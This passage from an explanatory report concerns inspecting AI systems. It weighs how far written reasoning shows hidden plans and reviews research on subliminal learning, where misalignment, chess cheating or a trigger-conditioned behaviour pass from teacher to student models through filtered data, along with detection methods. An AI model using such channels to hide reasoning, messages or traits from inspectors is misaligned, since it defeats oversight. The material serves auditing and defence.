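For now, the value of a transcript with no sign of a harmful plan depends mainly on how long the task was and how the developer trained the model:

| | Training put no pressure on the written reasoning | Training penalised what the reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task internally | Weak evidence, because it may not have written down its reasons | Very weak evidence, because it may have learned to leave them out |
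| The model has to write down its steps | Strong evidence, unless the text has many arbitrary choices | Moderate evidence, if the inspector has also checked for codes |

Reinforcement learning failed to produce steganographic reasoning in ordinary text, even when Schulz and colleagues rewarded it directly, which is why the lower right entry is not worse. But they did not test the most capable models, so the entry may not stay true for long.

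An inspector can find out which row applies by running the model on similar tasks without written reasoning. If the model does just as well, the transcript proves little. The number of steps alone is a poor guide. Leading models could almost solve the keep-or-flip task with ten steps and no writing, but with 24 steps GPT-5.5 could only guess. Models will also learn to do more internally, so the inspector has to repeat the test for each new model.

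The columns are harder to check, because the inspector usually has to rely on the developer's account of the training. Google applied its penalty by accident, so even an honest developer may not know that training has affected the reasoning. The inspector can ask for transcripts from different stages of training and compare how often the model mentioned shortcuts with how often it took them.

Where an inspector suspects that the text contains hidden steps, the comparison of informed and uninformed readers that Anwar and colleagues developed may help.

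All four entries concern plans that the model works out as it writes, not messages that it passes on. A model that cannot hide a long calculation in its reasoning may still be able to hide a password there for another program to read, because it already has the password and only needs to write it down.

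## Inspecting training data made by AI models

In distillation, developers train one language model, the student, to imitate text written by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) that a student can take on a trait of its teacher that the text never mentions. They called this subliminal learning. Because of it, reading the text before training and removing anything harmful may not prevent the student from acquiring the trait.

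### Owls in a list of numbers

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers, and it replied with sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers trained a student on the remaining replies. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls.
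5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models trained on a teacher model's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time. The figure was 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

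The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to harmful behaviour. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, but the student still gave harmful answers. They also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on maths problems, and kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

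The strength of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from none to about 30 percent. The share of answers naming whales rose from 0.6 to 48 percent, but the share naming cats rose only from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. In Llama 3.1, most of the traits they tried barely passed to the student.

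Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits by inspecting the data. They asked language models to classify it, gave a model many examples to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

The trait also did not pass between unrelated models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. The trait did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The abstract of the *Nature* article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the effect only for teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

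### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Its simplest form treats the model as linear, which is accurate for small changes.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The teacher then acquires a trait, which changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, on the inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately JΔ.

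Training reduces the squared difference between the outputs. One small step, with a size set by η, changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η(JΔ)ᵀ(JΔ) = η|JΔ|².

A square is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates. The argument does not depend on what those outputs are about.

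Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with two weights, a and b. Each model's answer to number questions is a + b, and its fondness for owls is a. The teacher's a then goes up by 0.1, which raises its number answers by 0.1. Those answers do not show which weight changed, so training the student on them raises both of its weights by 0.05. The student now gives the same number answers as the teacher and has half of the teacher's extra fondness for owls.

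A student from another family might calculate its number answers as b − a. Training it to raise those answers by 0.1 would raise b by 0.05 and lower a by 0.05, which would weaken its preference for owls.

The theorem covers only a single, sufficiently small step, whereas real training takes many. It also does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student, because it concerns the weights as a whole. If fondness for owls were equal to a − 2b, the first student's fondness would fall by 0.05, even though its weights had moved towards the teacher's.

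The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher was given an instruction but its weights were not changed. Liu and colleagues give a related argument for that case. They score each reply by the logarithm of how many times more probable the instruction makes it. Averaged over the teacher's own replies, this score is the relative entropy between its output with and without the instruction, so it is never negative. The replies therefore favour the trait on average, although any single reply may not.

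The effect appears to build up over many examples. The correlation between a single reply's score and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. Among students trained on groups of replies with different average scores, the correlation between a group's average and the change in the student after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. This may be why reading individual replies is so uninformative.

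Cloud and colleagues also tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In an earlier experiment, a student trained on a teacher's scores for images of every digit except 3 could still recognise 3s. Cloud and colleagues trained their student without any images of handwritten digits or any of the teacher's outputs that stand for the ten digits. It still learned to recognise digits by imitating the teacher's other outputs. Subliminal learning therefore does not require language or a hidden association between numbers and owls.

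### A key that nobody chose

In the owl experiment, the teacher's trait affected which numbers it generated, and training on those numbers passed the trait to the student. Because nobody was trying to send a message, this is closer to a side channel than to steganography, though a malicious developer could exploit it.

The shared starting weights act as a key. Training on the same numbers changes the favourite animal of a model with those starting weights, but has no such effect on a model with different ones. Unlike the prisoners' key, the inspector may be able to get this one by downloading the weights if the base model is public, or by asking the developer for them.

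People can produce harmful data without knowing it, so evidence that everyone who made the data was honest is not enough to show that the data is safe.

### An artefact of low-rank training?

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a restricted correction to them. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix, which full fine-tuning does not limit.

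Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was strongest at middle LoRA ranks. When the teacher was instructed to love wolves, students named wolves 1 percent of the time at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before each conversation. The rank 32 students trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the students named wolves only 13 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile and unstable way to pass on a trait.

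Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, students named cats 87 percent of the time at rank 1 and 3 percent of the time with full fine-tuning.

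With 500,000 sequences, however, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect. At higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences transferred less of the trait than two passes through 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom can memorise a small set of examples. With less freedom or more examples, the simplest way for it to fit the data may be to adopt the preference that produced them. Penalties on large changes to the weights, a common precaution against memorising, also strengthened the effect.

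This largely answers the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer at each rank, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much is typical. They also tested students with the same system prompt as in training, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts. The same data may be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, which makes it difficult to inspect in practice.

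### How the data carries a trait

Nief and colleagues describe two early explanations. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on a few tokens in the data that the teacher would have chosen differently without its trait. Excluding those tokens from the student's training removed the effect.

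Another explanation, log-linearity, comes from Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues. Liu and colleagues use a version of it in which the log-probability of a reply r to a question p, under a system prompt s, is roughly a product of two lists of numbers:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r).

One list depends on the system prompt and the other on the question and reply. Replies that the owl prompt makes more likely tend to point in the same direction as the prompt's effect. Training on many of them pushes the student model in that direction, as if it had received the prompt.

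If this is right, the data does not have to come from a model with the trait. Feng and colleagues explain how Aden-Ali's group selected examples from existing collections in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. If the owl prompt doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, each change is worth one bit, so the pair scores two. Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the student the trait, although the people or models that wrote them had no fondness for owls.

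Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between a trait and the data that carries it depends on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more 9s because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, random changes to the model's weights should blur them and weaken the trait's transfer from teacher to student. They made such changes and used the altered model as both teacher and student. The transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama.

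This suggests that accidental features of the weights carry much of the trait, which would explain why the two models have to share them. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test, on two small models, and do not consider it proof.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that traits carried by selected answers can pass between different models. Phantom transfer, a related effect in which a teacher answers ordinary questions, can also cross between models. Feng and colleagues report that those answers contain faint traces of the trait, which people and AI judges can often find by reading closely. Accidental features therefore cannot explain every case. Ordinary language may carry associations that many models share, while lists of numbers mostly carry the quirks of one model.

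### Faithful paraphrases

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether wording alone can carry a trait. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences that were not about animals. They kept only the paraphrases that an AI judge scored above 0.95 out of 1 for preserving the meaning, and removed any that contained words related to the animal.

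They then repeated the test with sentences expressing dislike of the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." This table shows how much more often students named the animal than students of a teacher with no favourite did:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Sentences expressing dislike (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
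| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (may be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Student models trained on thousands of insults to dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins when a teacher model that preferred dolphins had paraphrased the insults. When a teacher with no favourite animal paraphrased them, students named dolphins in 34 percent of their answers, close to the 32 percent for the untrained model.

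A second AI judge checked 4,000 paraphrases in each of the conditions with a strong effect. Among the paraphrases of dolphin insults, the researchers found only seven that softened or reversed the meaning. No human systematically checked the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may remain. The effect was also weak or doubtful for three of the five animals.

If an inspector has a biased model paraphrase the data, the paraphrases can pass that model's bias to a student with the same starting weights. Changing the data in a way the teacher does not control may help. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal.

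### From numbers to pictures

A trait learned from numbers can also show up in pictures. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images and that the image generator Qwen-Image uses to interpret prompts. The researchers trained students on 100,000 number sequences, then substituted them for the original Qwen3-VL-8B in Qwen-Image.

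Training a student on numbers from a cat-loving teacher made the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produce pictures of cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Owls, lions, leopards and tigers also became more common after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. The teachers' favourite colours and art styles hardly appeared in the pictures. The training seems to add a similar small shift to every word of a prompt, which is enough to change the animal but not the colour of a dress, because that depends mostly on the word "dress".

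The students often picked up the subject of the teacher's trait but not whether the teacher loved or hated it. When asked in text which animal they loved, students of a cat-hating teacher named cats 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65 percent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it.

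### Skills and conditional behaviour

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones:

| Trait | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of an arbitrary function (variation explained) | Almost no valid answers | 38% | 92% |
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
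| Trying to cheat in a chess game | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

The function came from a small network with random weights, so no model could have seen it before. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it, then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed all digits from this text, along with any words that appeared in the task's instructions.

The student could not have got its result by guessing, but it was far from mastering the function. A straight-line formula explains 27 percent of the variation. The student also trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each point, which gave it more to learn from than the teacher's text. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average. The text alone was enough for learning to count letters.

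Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, which trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. An inspector who tested this student only with male names would miss this behavior.

### Changing the base model

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher and student with different base models. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. Each produced 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that its own base model scored as most likely to carry the trait. This table shows how often students of owl-loving teachers named owls:

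| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The difference was even larger for harmful answers. A Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gave them 45 percent of the time, while every student whose teacher had a different base model from its own gave them less than 1 percent of the time.

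The precaution is much weaker if the two models have a common ancestor, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o apparently do, or if the data is ordinary language. It also doesn't help a developer who wants a model to learn from its own output.

### Searching the data

An inspector who has the base model can examine how training on the data would change it. Hadley and Gultepe calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would push the model's internal activity, and compared it with directions they already knew to represent particular animals.

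The two matched clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama, but only when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by adding such a direction to its internal activity. The gradients revealed nothing when the researchers had used an instruction instead, as in the owl experiment. The model's activity as it read the data revealed nothing in either case. Hadley and Gultepe doubt they would have identified the animals without knowing the right directions in advance.

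Hu and colleagues developed a search that does not need a list of suspected traits. It relies on the fact that, of all possible system prompts, the one the teacher actually had makes its replies most probable on average. Their method, SALVE, looks for that prompt:

1. It keeps the base model fixed and adjusts a string of 128 artificial tokens until they make the data as probable as possible.
2. It asks the model to put those tokens into words.
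3. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

Given number sequences from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt for the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". A similar earlier method named the right animal in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other methods never named it, and most returned gibberish or generic instructions.

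SALVE also found the trait in data from which the student had learned nothing. That makes it especially useful to an inspector who does not know how someone will train on the data, since a different training method might cause a model to learn the trait. SALVE also recovered descriptions of flattery and misalignment from answers that researchers had selected to carry those traits.

However, the method looks for a prompt, and a prompt may not capture every trait. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched their students at letter counting or predicting the function.

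### Searching the trained student

After training, the inspector can compare the student's weights with those of the base model. Amjith and colleagues measured how strongly the change in weights pointed towards each of 12,688 English words. The right word ranked first for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten".

The method always puts some word first, even for a student without a trait, so the inspector needs ordinary students for comparison. With ten ordinary students, the strength of the top result separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly. Given 30 possible answers, ranking them by the student's own probabilities put the trait first for at most 17 of 30 students, while using the weights put it first for at least 25.

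A trait that does not correspond to a word needs a different search. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, whereas different tasks call for different skills. The researchers therefore train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change that is similar each time.

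Suppose three datasets change the student by these amounts in two directions:

| Direction | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset | Average | Variance | Average divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.67 | 0.56 |

The skill accounts for most of the average change, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. The real method, STIFLE, does the same for all directions at once and does not require knowing which are traits.

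Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences with ten kinds of data, including numbers, names, code and news summaries. Removing the direction it found suppressed the preference with little effect on the student's performance. Exaggerating the direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which lets an inspector identify the trait.

STIFLE needs several datasets from the same teacher, and it returns a direction even when there is no trait. It also assumes that the trait appears consistently and is not needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues used one small model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which favours the method. They have not tested it on conditional behaviour, such as answering in French only after a female name.

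Other traits may be even harder to find. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) distinguishes traits tied to particular words from behaviour spread through the body of the network. The word-related traits could be detected and removed after training, but no audit of the finished model in that study detected the behaviour spread through the network.

### Testing how the student behaves

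An inspector can also question the student directly, but can easily ask about the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers in each of 30 settings. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of its student saying "green" more than the probability of it saying "emerald". An inspector should therefore test for related traits as well as the suspected one.

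The form of a question can also affect whether a student model reveals a trait. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's preferred animal in everyday answers. Egan and colleagues found that some students showed a trait clearly only when asked to reason step by step, as in their training examples. An inspector should first test with the system prompt and style used in training, then vary both.

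If the inspector knows which trait to worry about, the developer can try to block it during training. Liu and colleagues monitored how far a student model moved toward a trait and penalised movement beyond a set limit. This cut harmful answers in Qwen from 29.5 to 6.4 percent without reducing its accuracy at continuing number sequences. But the penalty covers only the traits the developer specifies.

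### Complex traits and full-scale training

Nobody has shown how well subliminal learning passes on the traits that would worry an inspector most, such as secretly favouring a government or behaving well only when someone is watching. Dubiński and colleagues used skills, conditional behaviour and cheating at chess as substitutes because the real traits are hard to produce and measure. They have not worked out which traits are passed on.

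The effect of scale is just as uncertain. The open models in these studies had at most 35 billion parameters, and most of the students trained on data from one teacher with one trait. A large developer may combine data from people and several models, which could dilute a trait. It may also use far more data, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments more data made the effect stronger. They say it is unclear whether the same patterns hold for other forms of distillation, such as when a model learns from feedback on its own output.

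An inspector should therefore ask which model wrote the data, what its base model was and what instructions it had. If possible, the inspector should also test the teacher, because a trait is likely to be stronger there than in the student. In the letter-counting experiment, the teacher was right 95 percent of the time and the student 60 percent. But testing the teacher could miss a trait that appears only under a certain condition, such as answering in French only after a female name, as easily as testing the student could.
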